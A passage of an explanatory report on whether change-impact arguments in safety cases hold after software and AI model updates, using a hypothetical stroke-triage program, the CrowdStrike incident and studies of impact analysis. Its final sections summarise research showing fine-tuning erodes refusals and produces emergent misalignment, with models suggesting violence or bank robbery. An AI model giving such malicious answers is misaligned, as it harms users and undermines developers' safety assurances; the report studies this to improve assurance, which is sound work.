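# Safety Cases for Software and Model Updates: Do Change-Impact Arguments Hold?

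## What it means to argue that an update leaves risk unchanged

A change-impact argument is a written argument that an update does not increase a system's risk, so evidence about the earlier version still applies to the new one. Developers write these arguments to avoid repeating a full safety assessment, for example after changing the software in an aircraft's mission computer or retraining a medical AI model. The earlier version, its evidence and its conditions of use together form the baseline.

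The assessment behind the baseline often takes the form of a safety case. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Safe here means acceptably safe, since no system is free of risk. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry was the first to adopt the practice, in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after the accidents of the 1980s. Regulators in these industries began to set safety goals and left developers to show how they had met them.

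Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, divide a safety case into four elements. Requirements, which other writers call claims or objectives, state what has to be true for the system to count as safe. Evidence consists of tests, analyses and studies. The argument explains why the evidence supports the requirements, and the context records the assumptions and operating limits within which the argument holds. The burden of proof lies with the developer. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a system counts as unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is safe.

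A hypothetical hospital sends every brain scan to a program that looks for signs of a stroke. When the program finds signs of one, it moves that scan to the top of the radiologists' list. The radiologists still read every scan. The main hazard is that the program fails to flag a stroke, so the patient's scan waits in the ordinary queue and treatment starts late.

Version A, the version in use, has a safety case whose top claim is that the model is acceptably safe for sorting adult emergency scans at this hospital. The evidence includes a test on old scans, in which a short program, the scoring script, compared version A's flags with specialists' diagnoses and counted the missed strokes. The context covers the hospital's scanners, its patient mix and an assumption that radiologists respond promptly to a flag. The developer has now retrained the model on additional scans to make version B,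 and wants to keep version A's safety case. An engineer may have replaced the scoring script at the same time.

### Why developers avoid starting again

The most obvious reason is the cost of recertification. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues (2007) wrote *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* on behalf of a group of avionics companies that had shared their experience of certifying aircraft software. They report that, for all but trivial changes, the cost of recertifying a changed system depended on the size and complexity of the whole system, even when the change was small. For many changes, it approached or exceeded the cost of the original certification. They give no figures and were developing a method to solve the problem, but the companies had paid these costs themselves.

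Part of the expense arises because the parts of a safety case depend on one another. Kelly and McDermid describe a "ripple effect", in which a single change forces many others across requirements, argument and evidence, and engineers have to find them in poorly structured documents. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a systematic review of maintenance methods, found that companies still updated safety cases by hand, with errors and at high cost.

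High certification costs can also harm safety. Fenn and colleagues hoped that cheaper certification would reduce the need to certify changes in batches. Batching delays repairs, so people keep using a version with known faults. A sound change-impact argument would let developers release those repairs sooner.

AI systems add to the pressure because developers change them often. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI systems with aircraft software, which developers freeze after certification. An AI application may also depend on another company's language model, which that company can update without notice. The application's owner may then not know that there is an update to assess.

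### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A developer who says that version B is "no worse" might mean any of the following:

- The update adds no new hazard.
- Risk is no greater than before.
- Tests detected no increase in risk.

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, while risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Version B could have the same hazards as version A and still miss more strokes, which would raise the risk. It could also introduce a new hazard but lower the total risk, if it reduced other risks by more than the new hazard added.

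The difference between "no increase detected" and "no greater risk" matters more, because a developer can mistake the first for the second. A test on ten scans will usually miss a new fault that affects one scan in a hundred. If an update introduces a fault in detecting one kind of stroke, a test without any strokes of that kind will miss it, however many scans it includes.

Lee and colleagues provide a template for safety cases after an update that mixes the two claims. The top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". One supporting argument is that the new version shows "no statistically significant degradation" on safety benchmarks, meaning no drop too large to attribute to chance. Other supporting arguments include a formal procedure for making changes, safety indicators that must stay within preset bounds, and an audit trail. But the statistical argument reverses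 the burden of proof. The smaller the test, the larger a drop must be to reach significance, so a developer who tests less finds it easier to pass.

A better form appears in the same paper, in a template for comparing an AI system with an existing process whose own safety nobody has rigorously validated. There the developer has to show, with a stated level of confidence, that

Δ ≤ δ

where Δ is the risk of the new system minus the risk of the old one, and δ is the non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening that will still count as "no worse". The developer must fix δ before testing. A small test leaves a wide range of plausible values for Δ, and if some of them lie above δ the update fails. Under this rule, testing less makes it harder to pass.

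Passing the test shows only that measured risk has risen by at most δ, which is slightly weaker than showing that "risk is no greater". Someone must still justify the choice of δ and show that the measurement tracks real harm.

### What counts as a change

Some updates alter only ordinary code, such as a fix to the routine that fetches scans from the scanner. Others alter the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to an input. Retraining computes the weights again, usually from new or additional data. Fine-tuning starts from existing weights and continues training on a narrower set of examples. Compression reduces the memory the weights need, for instance by storing each number less precisely, so the model runs faster or on cheaper hardware.

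Behaviour can also change while the weights stay the same. Many products that use a language model put a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, ahead of the user's input. A developer can rewrite this prompt in minutes, or connect the model to new tools, such as a search engine or a patient database. Buhl and colleagues include safeguards and access rules in the description of the system that a safety case covers, so removing a filter or opening the system to the public is a change even if nobody touches the model. In their sketch of a safety case, the developer allows in advance for a certain amount of improvement from better prompting and further training, and must write a new case once the system exceeds that allowance.

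Conditions of use can change without any engineering work. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, lists new tasks, users and authority policies among the changes after which a safety claim can lapse "without an obvious failure". If the hospital began sending children's scans to version A, the software would be unchanged, but the safety case would no longer cover what it does.

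Finally, evaluation tooling includes everything used to turn a model into a test result: the tasks, prompts, surrounding software, test sandbox, graders and statistics. A new scoring script doesn't change the risk to patients, but it can invalidate the comparison between versions, because a difference in scores may then come from the script.

Jaradat and Bate warn in *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk* that seemingly minor changes can have a major effect on a safety case because its parts depend so heavily on one another. Separately, laws differ on how big a change must be to require a new assessment.

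### The premises of the argument

Nobody can observe version B's risk in real use before the hospital starts to use it. The developer has to infer it, and the inference needs all of these premises:

1. The baseline case was sound.
2. The description of the change is complete.
3. The developer has traced the effects of the change through the system and the safety evidence.
4. The tests would reveal an increase in harm if there were one.
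5. The tests still measure the same thing as they did for the baseline.
6. The use and the environment are the same as before.

The argument first needs a sound baseline, because it only compares the new version's risk with the old version's. If version A was never acceptably safe, proving that version B is no riskier doesn't show whether the hospital should use either. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that a safety case can degenerate into paperwork that does little for safety, a danger highlighted by an official review after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. They also concede that robust evidence for the effectiveness of safety cases is lacking, and that industries adopt them largely because the idea looks sensible. A baseline can also become outdated. Kelly and McDermid point out that the first safety case relies on predictions of how the system and its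 operators will behave, so experience will almost inevitably force revisions even if nobody changes the system.

It is hard to describe a change completely. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, set out conditions under which reusing an old test result leads to the same release decision as running the test again. The developer must have declared every input that can alter the result and recorded the exact version of each. The test must give the same answer whenever those inputs are the same, or else the same statistical rule must be applied to the reused result and the new run. Whoever approves the release must check that all these conditions are met. If an input is missing from the list, the old result still looks valid, and checking the records against the list cannot reveal the omission.

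To find out how often such gaps occur, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 saved revisions of 714 public machine-learning projects. All used Data Version Control, which reruns a step only when one of its declared inputs changes. In 3.3% of the revisions, this rule allowed a result to be reused even though code or settings behind it had changed, and this happened at least once in 31% of the projects. The steps that evaluate models, and so produce the evidence, were the most exposed. A manual check of 40 cases confirmed an omission in 36. Public projects are not a representative sample of industrial ones, so a medical supplier's rate could be higher or lower.

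Version B could not meet these conditions for most of its evidence anyway. Retraining changes the model, and nearly every test of how well the program finds strokes depends on the model, so version A's count of missed strokes does not by itself show how many version B would miss. The developer can reuse tests of the scan-fetching code largely unchanged, but has to either retest stroke detection on version B or argue that the old results are still informative about it.

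Tracing the effects means following them through indirect links. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, give the example of a component that engineers run for a long time to measure its reliability. The reliability figure goes into a table of the ways each part can fail, and the table goes into a calculation of how failures combine to cause an accident. If the component changes, the accident calculation is out of date, even though it is two steps removed from the test. Kelly and McDermid propose a procedure for following such links in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram language for safety arguments.

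The premise that the tests would reveal harm is easily confused with the premise that the update works. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will behave, states the difference: "Successful adaptation is not evidence that safety survived the update." Version B might find more strokes overall but fewer of one rare kind, and a single average would hide the loss. Separately, if the new scoring script counts doubtful cases as correct where the old one counted them as missed, version B's score will rise with no benefit to any patient.

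The way people use a system can also stop matching its safety case. Kelly and McDermid describe train drivers who hear a warning buzzer so often that they learn to cancel it by reflex. The safety case had assumed that drivers would act on the warning, which stopped being true even though the equipment hadn't changed. An update can cause a similar change in behavior. If version B flags more healthy scans, radiologists may start to ignore its flags, even though their prompt response was part of the context for version A's safety case.

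Because the developer needs every premise, the argument is no stronger than the weakest of them. A large and careful test of version B cannot make up for a scoring script that nobody has checked. A reviewer who is 95% confident in each of the six premises can be at most 95% confident that all six hold, and only about 74% confident if the doubts are independent. If a premise is false, version B may still be no more dangerous than version A, but the developer, who has the burden of proof, has not yet shown this.

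## Listing the change and tracing its effects

Change-impact analysis begins with a record of every difference between the baseline and the new version. The developer then works out which parts of the system and its safety evidence those differences affect. If a difference is missing from the record, nobody traces its effects or chooses tests for them, so the argument can be wrong even if the rest of the analysis is done carefully.

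### What the record has to identify

A system's configuration is its parts and the links between them at a given moment. Kelly and McDermid extend the term to the elements of a safety case and the links between them. A developer who has recorded the full configuration before and after a change can compare the two item by item. This catches more than a changelog, which lists only the changes somebody noticed and wrote down.

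For an AI system, the weights are only one of the items to record. The hypothetical stroke program might need a record like this:

| Item | What the developer records | How a change could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A checksum of the file | Retraining can alter which strokes the program finds |
| Training data | The list of scans and their diagnoses | New scans may come from a type of scanner that this hospital doesn't use |
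| Prompts and settings | Any standing instructions, and the score above which the program flags a scan | A lower threshold finds more strokes but flags more healthy scans |
| Serving software | Versions of the programs that prepare images and run the model | A new image library may resize scans differently |
| Hardware | Processor type and number format | Different rounding can move a borderline scan across the threshold |
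| Safeguards | Version and settings of the alarm that warns staff when the program stops | Without the alarm, staff may take silence for a healthy scan |
| Tools | Databases and other programs that the model can use | Errors in a patient database could affect the flags |
| Evaluation tooling | Versions of the scoring script and the test scans | A new script can change the score of an identical model |

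A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If a single number in the file changes, the checksum almost certainly changes too. A name gives weaker protection, because an engineer can replace the file behind "stroke-model-latest" without changing the name.

Some developers rent a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the supplier's computers. They can't calculate a checksum of the model's weights because they never receive them. The supplier might compress the model, edit a hidden instruction or move to other hardware without changing the model's name. A contract can require a fixed version and advance notice of changes. Developers can also check for changes without relying on the supplier's honesty, by sending the same set of inputs at regular intervals. Language models usually choose their words partly at random,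 so one different answer is weak evidence of a change, and the developer has to compare many answers to each input. Even if the answers match, the model may have changed in how it responds to inputs the developer didn't send.

A list of versions is more useful when the developer connects it to the evidence. Jaradat and Graydon propose giving each item of evidence an "input manifest", which lists everything that went into producing it, with version numbers. In their example of a fuel monitor for heavy road vehicles, engineers have analysed version 1.0 of the software design and shown that the program can't get stuck in an endless loop. Moving one component's tasks into another then creates version 1.1. A computer could search the manifests for version 1.0 and mark the analysis as out of date, even if everyone had forgotten that it depended on the design. The same search would pick out version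 A's stroke test as soon as the weights changed.

Jaradat and Graydon had not yet implemented these checks or tried them on a real project. The search also finds only the inputs that somebody entered in a manifest. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed machine-learning projects and found that people leave inputs out.

### A data file that crashed millions of computers

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows devices (The Hacker News, 2024). CrowdStrike's customers run a program called the Falcon sensor on each computer, and the company regularly sends the sensor small data files that describe new forms of attack to look for.

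The update was one of these data files, not a new release of the sensor. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that engineers had developed a template for this kind of detection, tested it through the company's standard process and built it into the sensor. The template defined 21 input fields, but the sensor code supplied only 20 values. When the July file made the sensor look for a 21st value, it read past the end of the list and crashed the computer.

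In its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), CrowdStrike attributes the crash to a combination of three faults. The program that checked data files before release was written for 21 inputs, but the sensor received only 20. The sensor could read past the end of its list of inputs. No test had covered a file that required a specific value in the 21st field rather than a wildcard, which matches anything. CrowdStrike says earlier files had performed as expected in production.

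The change record "new data file, same sensor" would have been accurate but would not have revealed the danger. The sensor already contained the mismatch, and the new file only triggered it. To find it, the developer would have had to record how many fields each component expected and compare the numbers. The stroke program could fail in a similar way if a new settings file activated a routine that version A contained but had never used. Version A's tests and months of service would provide no evidence about that routine.

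This is a company's account of its own failure, and a single incident can't show how often data updates cause harm. But the incident does show that unchanged program code doesn't make an update safe to leave out of the analysis.

### Following a change through the safety argument

Kelly and McDermid trace a change through a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which draws claims as rectangles and evidence as circles. Lines connect each claim to the claims or evidence that support it, and to the context in which it holds. Their process has five steps:

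1. Recognise that something has challenged the safety case.
2. Find the requirement, item of evidence or piece of context that it challenges, and put a cross through it in the diagram.
3. Follow the lines to every claim that the challenge might affect.
4. Decide how to repair the argument.
5. Make the repair, starting with the highest damaged claim and working down to the evidence.

They call steps 1 to 3 the damage phase and steps 4 and 5 the recovery phase. A small argument for the stroke program shows how this works. In it, G marks a claim (a "goal" in GSN), E evidence, C context and A an assumption.

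| Label | Content | Place in the argument | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | The program is acceptably safe for sorting adult emergency scans at this hospital | Top claim | Challenged |
| G2 | The program flags at least 95% of strokes | Supports G1 | Challenged |
| G3 | Every new scan reaches the program | Supports G1 | Marked, then cleared |
| G4 | Radiologists read unflagged scans within an hour | Supports G1 | Challenged |
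| E1 | Version A's results on old scans | Supports G2 | Out of date |
| E2 | Tests of the scan-fetching code | Supports G3 | Marked, then cleared |
| E3 | Waiting times from the months when version A was in use | Supports G4 | Out of date |
| C1 | The hospital's scanners and patient mix | Context for G1 | Unchanged |
| A1 | Radiologists respond promptly to a flag | Assumption for G1 | In doubt |

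Comparing the records shows that the weights have changed. The developer puts a cross through E1 because it describes a model with different weights. G2 has no other support, so it is now challenged, and so is G1 above it.

A challenge to context spreads further, to the claim the context belongs to and everything beneath that claim. A1 is in doubt because radiologists may respond more slowly if version B raises more false alarms. A1 belongs to the top claim, so the rule marks every claim and every item of evidence in the argument, including G3, which is only about delivering scans to the program. Kelly and McDermid make the rules pessimistic on purpose, so that they mark every possible effect and a safety engineer then decides which ones are real.

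An analysis can go wrong at those decisions. The developer can clear G3 and E2 after confirming that version B accepts images in the same format and that the scan-fetching code is the same. The update can still affect E3, which looks unrelated to the model because it contains only waiting times. Suppose version A flagged 10% of scans and version B flags 20%. More scans now go ahead of the ordinary queue, so unflagged scans wait longer, and some of those will show strokes that the program missed. The diagram doesn't explain this connection, so the engineer has to know how the hospital's queue works to find it.

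Kelly and McDermid suggest that engineers write down why each time they decide a marked element is unaffected, so that others can check the decision later. They also acknowledge that GSN records only some of the dependencies in a safety case. If one item of evidence depends on another, engineers have to trace that link separately before they use the diagram.

The developer can repair the argument by weakening a requirement, restricting the context or producing new evidence. For the stroke program, that could mean accepting a lower figure in G2, using version B with only one type of scanner, or testing version B on the old scans. Weakening G2 would keep the argument consistent but expose patients to a higher risk, so the developer could no longer claim that version B was as safe as version A.

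A repair can cause new problems. If version B flags too many healthy scans, the developer might raise the threshold score for flagging a scan. That would shorten the priority list and help restore A1 and G4. But the program would also flag fewer strokes, so any test of G2 at the old threshold would be out of date. The developer therefore has to treat the repair as a new change and repeat the steps.

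Kelly and McDermid work through an example from a nuclear reactor's control system, where the claim is that a shutdown mechanism responds in less than 5 seconds. The evidence is an analysis of the code, which gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and a set of tests. Engineers later discover a flaw in the analysis tool. The reactor hasn't changed, but the 2.7-second figure is no longer reliable. The tests still support the 5-second claim with room to spare, so the claim still holds, though its support is weaker until the engineers repeat the analysis with a corrected tool. If the new figure were 2.9 seconds, they would have to restate the claim about the worst case, but the 5-second claim would stand.

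A developer who expects updates can plan for this by building in a margin and using more than one kind of evidence. If version A had found 98% of strokes when G2 required only 95%, G2 would hold even if version B found slightly fewer. The developer would still have to test version B to measure the drop.

### How much people and tools miss

The damage phase depends on how well the people carrying it out predict the effects of a change. Researchers measure these predictions by precision, the share of predicted effects that turn out to be real, and recall, the share of real effects that were predicted. A change-impact argument depends mainly on recall, because a false alarm leads to an unnecessary check, whereas a missed effect leaves outdated evidence in the safety case.

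Lindvall and Sandahl (1998), in *How Well Do Experienced Software Developers Predict Software Change*, studied an industrial software project over four years. As part of their normal work on two releases, experienced developers predicted which classes, or units of program code, they would have to change to meet each new requirement. Most of their predictions were correct, but they changed many more classes than they had predicted. They were also unaware of their strengths and weaknesses at prediction, so their confidence would have been a poor guide to what they had missed.

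The developers in that study made their predictions before they started the work, partly to help plan projects. A safety engineer who examines a finished update can already see from the record which files changed, but still has to predict what those files affect.

People also disagree with one another about which parts depend on which. Tóth (2010), in *A comparison of programmers’ opinions in change impact analysis*, asked eleven programmers to examine a Java program of 30 classes that none of them knew. Two were professional developers and nine were students, five of them doctoral. For each of seven pieces of code, they identified everything a change might affect. Tóth also ran five automated analyses. Some followed the links in the code, and others searched the program's history for files that had often changed together.

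Together, the programmers and the algorithms identified 118 dependencies between classes. Individual programmers found between 6 and 39 of them. On average, a programmer found 22% of the dependencies in which one piece of code calls another, which are among the easiest to see, and 12% of those that came from tracing data and control through the program. But an average of 18% of the dependencies that a programmer named appeared in none of the automated results.

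Tóth then showed the programmers the combined list and asked them to judge each dependency. They now accepted 49% of the call dependencies on average, more than twice the share they had found unaided. Some also changed their minds. For one professional developer, only 16% of the dependencies he identified in either round appeared in both. No correct answer was available, so these figures measure disagreement rather than accuracy. Tóth warns that results from one small program may not apply to others. For safety work, the increase in the second round suggests giving engineers a list of candidates to accept or reject instead of asking them to list dependencies from scratch.

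A developer can estimate how much affected evidence has been missed by comparing lists that two engineers make separately. Suppose one engineer lists 20 items of evidence that version B affects and the other lists 15, with 10 items on both lists. The second engineer found half of the first engineer's items. If that engineer also found half of all the affected items, the total is about 30. The two lists together contain 25 different items, so about 5 are missing. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The calculation assumes that the engineers work independently and that all items are equally easy to find. If both tend to overlook the same obscure links, the estimate will be too low.

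Automated analysis can search more code than a person can, but it often produces too many false alarms. *Do Programmers do Change Impact Analysis?*, by Jiang, McMillan and Santelices, reviews several earlier experiments. In one, Gethers and colleagues tested a combined method on change requests from four Java systems. Its best recall was 75%, so it missed at least a quarter of the affected code, and its best precision was 18%, so more than four out of five warnings were false. Another team traced the effects of 147 changes at the engineering company ABB, using a broad setting of its tool. For about 45% of the changes, the tool marked more than 300,000 lines of code, which is too much to review for a routine update.

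Programmers may not do the analysis at all unless someone requires it. Jiang and colleagues filmed nine programmers as each tried to repair two faults in unfamiliar open-source programs. None used an impact-analysis tool, although they were free to install one. They opened six files on average between first seeing a piece of code and first changing it. After a change, they typically opened no other file before running the program to see whether it worked, usually within a minute.

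In the same paper, Jiang and colleagues surveyed 35 programmers, 26 of whom had never heard of change-impact analysis. After reading a definition, most of those 26 said they already did it. Of the nine who knew the term, only four said they did it. When asked what they would do first after applying a possible fix, 17 chose to run the program, 17 chose to check the effects of the change, and one chose neither.

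These results come from ordinary programming, where people can often fix a mistake after it appears. The filmed programmers also knew that nobody would use their fixes, and some participants said they normally leave the wider checks to a testing team. Developers of safety-critical systems have stronger reasons to look for a change's effects in advance, and their standards usually require it.

### What happens in safety-critical companies

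de la Vara, Borg and colleagues (2016), in *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice*, received 97 valid responses from people who had worked on such analyses. They came from 28 countries and 16 fields of application, and worked with 47 different safety standards. Respondents most often did the analysis while a system was still in development, and entirely by hand. Poor tool support was the most frequent difficulty. No respondent reported a commercial impact-analysis tool that covered every type of safety evidence.

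According to de la Vara and colleagues, most safety standards require impact analysis but give only general guidance on how to do it, and some do not clearly state when it is necessary. They cite the Ariane 5 rocket accident as a classic example of what can result from an inadequate analysis. Their survey was a web questionnaire from a decade ago, open to anyone with relevant experience, so its respondents may not be typical. It asked people how they worked, so it cannot show how many effects they missed.

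*Software Engineers’ Information Seeking Behavior in Change Impact Analysis* (Borg, Alégroth and Runeson, 2017) reports interviews with 14 engineers in Sweden and India at a company that makes industrial automation systems. The company's software contains more than a million lines of code. Before anyone adds a change to that code, a developer has to complete a report with twelve questions, including whether the problem is safety-critical, which documents need revision and which tests to run again. The completed reports form part of the safety case that the company presents to an outside assessor.

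The company had also spent heavily on trace links, which are recorded connections between a piece of code, the requirement it meets and the tests that check it. Only three of the 14 engineers found the links very useful for impact analysis. Three said the links did not help, and most of the others found them somewhat helpful. Engineers also asked colleagues, read design documents and searched old fault reports. Two complained that they could search only the titles of fault reports, not the descriptions or crash logs.

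Borg and colleagues asked how engineers decide that a change affects nothing except the code. The engineers relied largely on experience, and three of them considered the question difficult. One manager said, "Our developers are skilled, if they say no impact I trust them". This trust has some basis, because the developer who completes a report has usually written both the component and its documentation. But Lindvall and Sandahl's developers were experienced too, and they underestimated the extent of their changes without knowing it. A "no impact" answer deserves at least as much scrutiny as the others, because it lets a developer keep old evidence without repeating the work.

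Past reports can't show how often these answers are wrong. De la Vara and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Borg and others examined more than 10,000 impact reports from a power and automation company and identified the code, requirements, design documents and tests involved in past changes. These reports contain only the effects that engineers found. To count the ones they missed, researchers would have to find later faults and trace each one to the report in which engineers should have predicted it.

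### What better tools can add

Researchers have tried to reduce the dependence on memory by linking the safety case to a formal model of the system, so that a computer can follow the links. For example, *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems* (Kokaly, Salay and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that compares the old and new system models, finds the parts that a change might affect, and follows the links from those parts into the GSN argument. It then labels each element of the safety case "revise" if the wording may no longer fit the system, "recheck" if a claim may no longer be true, or "reuse" if the element can stay as it is.

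The example is a car whose powered sliding door must not operate above 15 km/h. The main controller checks the speed, and a second switch independently cuts power to the door if the car is moving too fast. When the designers remove the second switch, the method labels eight elements of the safety case "revise" and four "recheck".

Kokaly and colleagues estimate the resulting effort by counting 2 units for each revision and 1 for each recheck. A claim takes more effort to revise if it mentions more parts of the system, because an engineer has to go through all of them. The total is 48 units. When the links connect the system to individual terms in a claim, rather than to the claim as a whole, the engineer needs to revise only the references to the missing switch. This lowers the total by about 42%, to 28 units.

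The costs are assumptions and the example is small, so the percentage is weak evidence of savings in industry. It also measures only a reduction in work; the refined method labels the same twelve elements as before. Kokaly and colleagues say their method never misses an affected element, but this guarantee requires complete links between the system and the safety case. If somebody forgot to link the hospital's waiting times to the number of flags, the method would miss the connection too.

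The method also can't show when a new component needs a new claim. Suppose that version B can mark healthy scans as "no stroke", which version A never did. Radiologists might then postpone reading those scans, creating a hazard that the old safety case doesn't cover. The method would label the existing claims correctly but wouldn't show that a claim about this hazard is missing.

Safety contracts can limit how far a change spreads. A contract specifies what a component guarantees as long as certain conditions hold. For the stroke program, it might state that if images arrive in the agreed format, the model will flag at least 95% of strokes and at most 10% of healthy scans. If version B meets the contract, the developer has good reason to leave the claims about queues and radiologists unchanged, because these depend on the number of flags and not on how the model produces them.

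*Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, 2018) also uses contracts to monitor a system in operation. Engineers record the limits on which the safety case relies and compare them with operating data. The hospital could count flagged scans daily and discover within a week that version B was exceeding its limit. Missed strokes would take longer to detect because someone must first compare the program's flags with the final diagnoses. Jaradat calls the approach promising and the finding preliminary.

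The developer would have to set a separate limit for any rare kind of stroke whose results the overall figure could hide, because a contract covers only what its terms state.

Methods that follow links work best when a system has many parts with separate functions. An engineer who changes the scan-fetching code can often show that it has no connection to the image-sorting code. A neural network has no such separate parts, since retraining can alter all of its weights and each output may depend on any of them. The engineer can therefore trace the change only to the model as a whole, and can't use the trace to predict which scans version B will handle differently.

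## Why a small change to a trained model can have wide effects

Engineers who trace a change through ordinary code can stop where the connections between its parts end. A trained model has no such stopping point, because its outputs share the same weights. Imagine a stroke program with only two weights, w₁ and w₂. It measures two features of each scan, x₁ and x₂, and calculates a score:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

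Suppose version A gave too low a score to a stroke with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. Training raises the score by moving each weight in proportion to its feature, so w₁ rises by 2η and w₂ by η, where η is a small step. The score of any other scan then changes by

Δs = η(2x₁ + x₂)

This is zero only if 2x₁ + x₂ = 0, so correcting one scan has changed the scores of nearly all the others. A healthy scan with similar features moves closer to being flagged, and a stroke scan with two negative features moves further from being flagged.

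Real networks have millions or billions of weights and more complicated formulas, but a small update works in roughly the same way. Each output changes by the sum, over all the weights, of the change in the weight times the output's sensitivity to that weight. The size of the update sets an upper limit on this sum, but that limit is for the case where every weight moves in the worst possible direction, so it is usually far above the real change. The actual effect depends on the update's direction. A developer can calculate it for a scan in the test set, or more easily run version B on that scan, but neither is possible for scans the hospital hasn't taken yet.

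### Harmless training data

Most experiments on how far an update's effects spread use language models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Researchers can then train a model on something unrelated and measure how often it still refuses.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models that are now old, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They used public collections of ordinary instructions and answers and went through the data once. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the answers for harm. With one collection, Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Safety consistently declined more in some categories,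 including malware and fraud, than in others.

Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data only partly solved the problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 21.8% with 250 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, still four times the original figure.

*SafeTune* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model with 3 billion weights on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors lowered its score on a test of medical knowledge from 52.5% to 50.6%. But the share of harmful requests it refused in a standard test fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A developer who tested only medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals. One repair method, which adjusts the weights directly, brought refusals back up to 72.0%. In a separate run, the same method at full strength cut refusals to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%.

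Training a model on medical data can improve or weaken its safety, so a reviewer can't tell which happened from the entry "fine-tuned on medical data" in a change record. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that safety improved in one medical model family, UltraMedical, but fell in three others. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese medical conversations, medical versions of the Qwen3 model scored lower on safety than the originals at both sizes tested, and the larger model's score fell more.

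### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Narrow training can also produce new behaviour far outside the task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

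How often misaligned answers appear depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original study's 20% rate came from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate on 48 questions chosen in advance was 6%, which is the fairer estimate.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, reproduced the effect with incorrect answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money fast, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models that researchers had made misaligned with medical, financial and sports data. Between 27% and 35%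 of their answers to 168 questions outside those fields were misaligned.

Such an effect can come from training very few numbers. Many developers fine-tune with an adapter, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains two much smaller matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix. In a rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind, these are a single column and a single row, so for a 5,000 by 5,000 weight matrix, training sets 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter in a model with 14 billion weights. However, they amplified the adapter's contribution with a large scaling factor of 256, so the number of trained values is a poor measure of how far an update moves the model.

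Emergent misalignment is also far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on flawed code, twice each with different random seeds, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned both times, and three others did so once. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that in two model families, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, training on flawed code caused emergent misalignment only in versions specialised for programming. This pattern may have exceptions, because one of the three models that became misaligned once in Schreiber and Goldstein's tests was a Llama model not specialised for programming.

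Superficial features of the data can mislead researchers. Rao and colleagues at first found that about 40 examples of good financial advice realigned a misaligned model, and that more bad advice could not make it misaligned again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the bad advice did make the model misaligned again.

Models can become misaligned even when the training data isn't malicious. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports that 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences.

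Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets to find out which behaviours change. They tested the models with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination. For each dataset, they left out test items from the same field as the training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed in which behaviours had become worse. Two updates with the same overall rate could therefore need different changes to a safety case.

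### Compression

Compression changes the weights without any new training data. With 4 bits per weight, only 16 values are possible, so the computer rounds each weight to one of them. The rounding errors don't necessarily average out like random noise.

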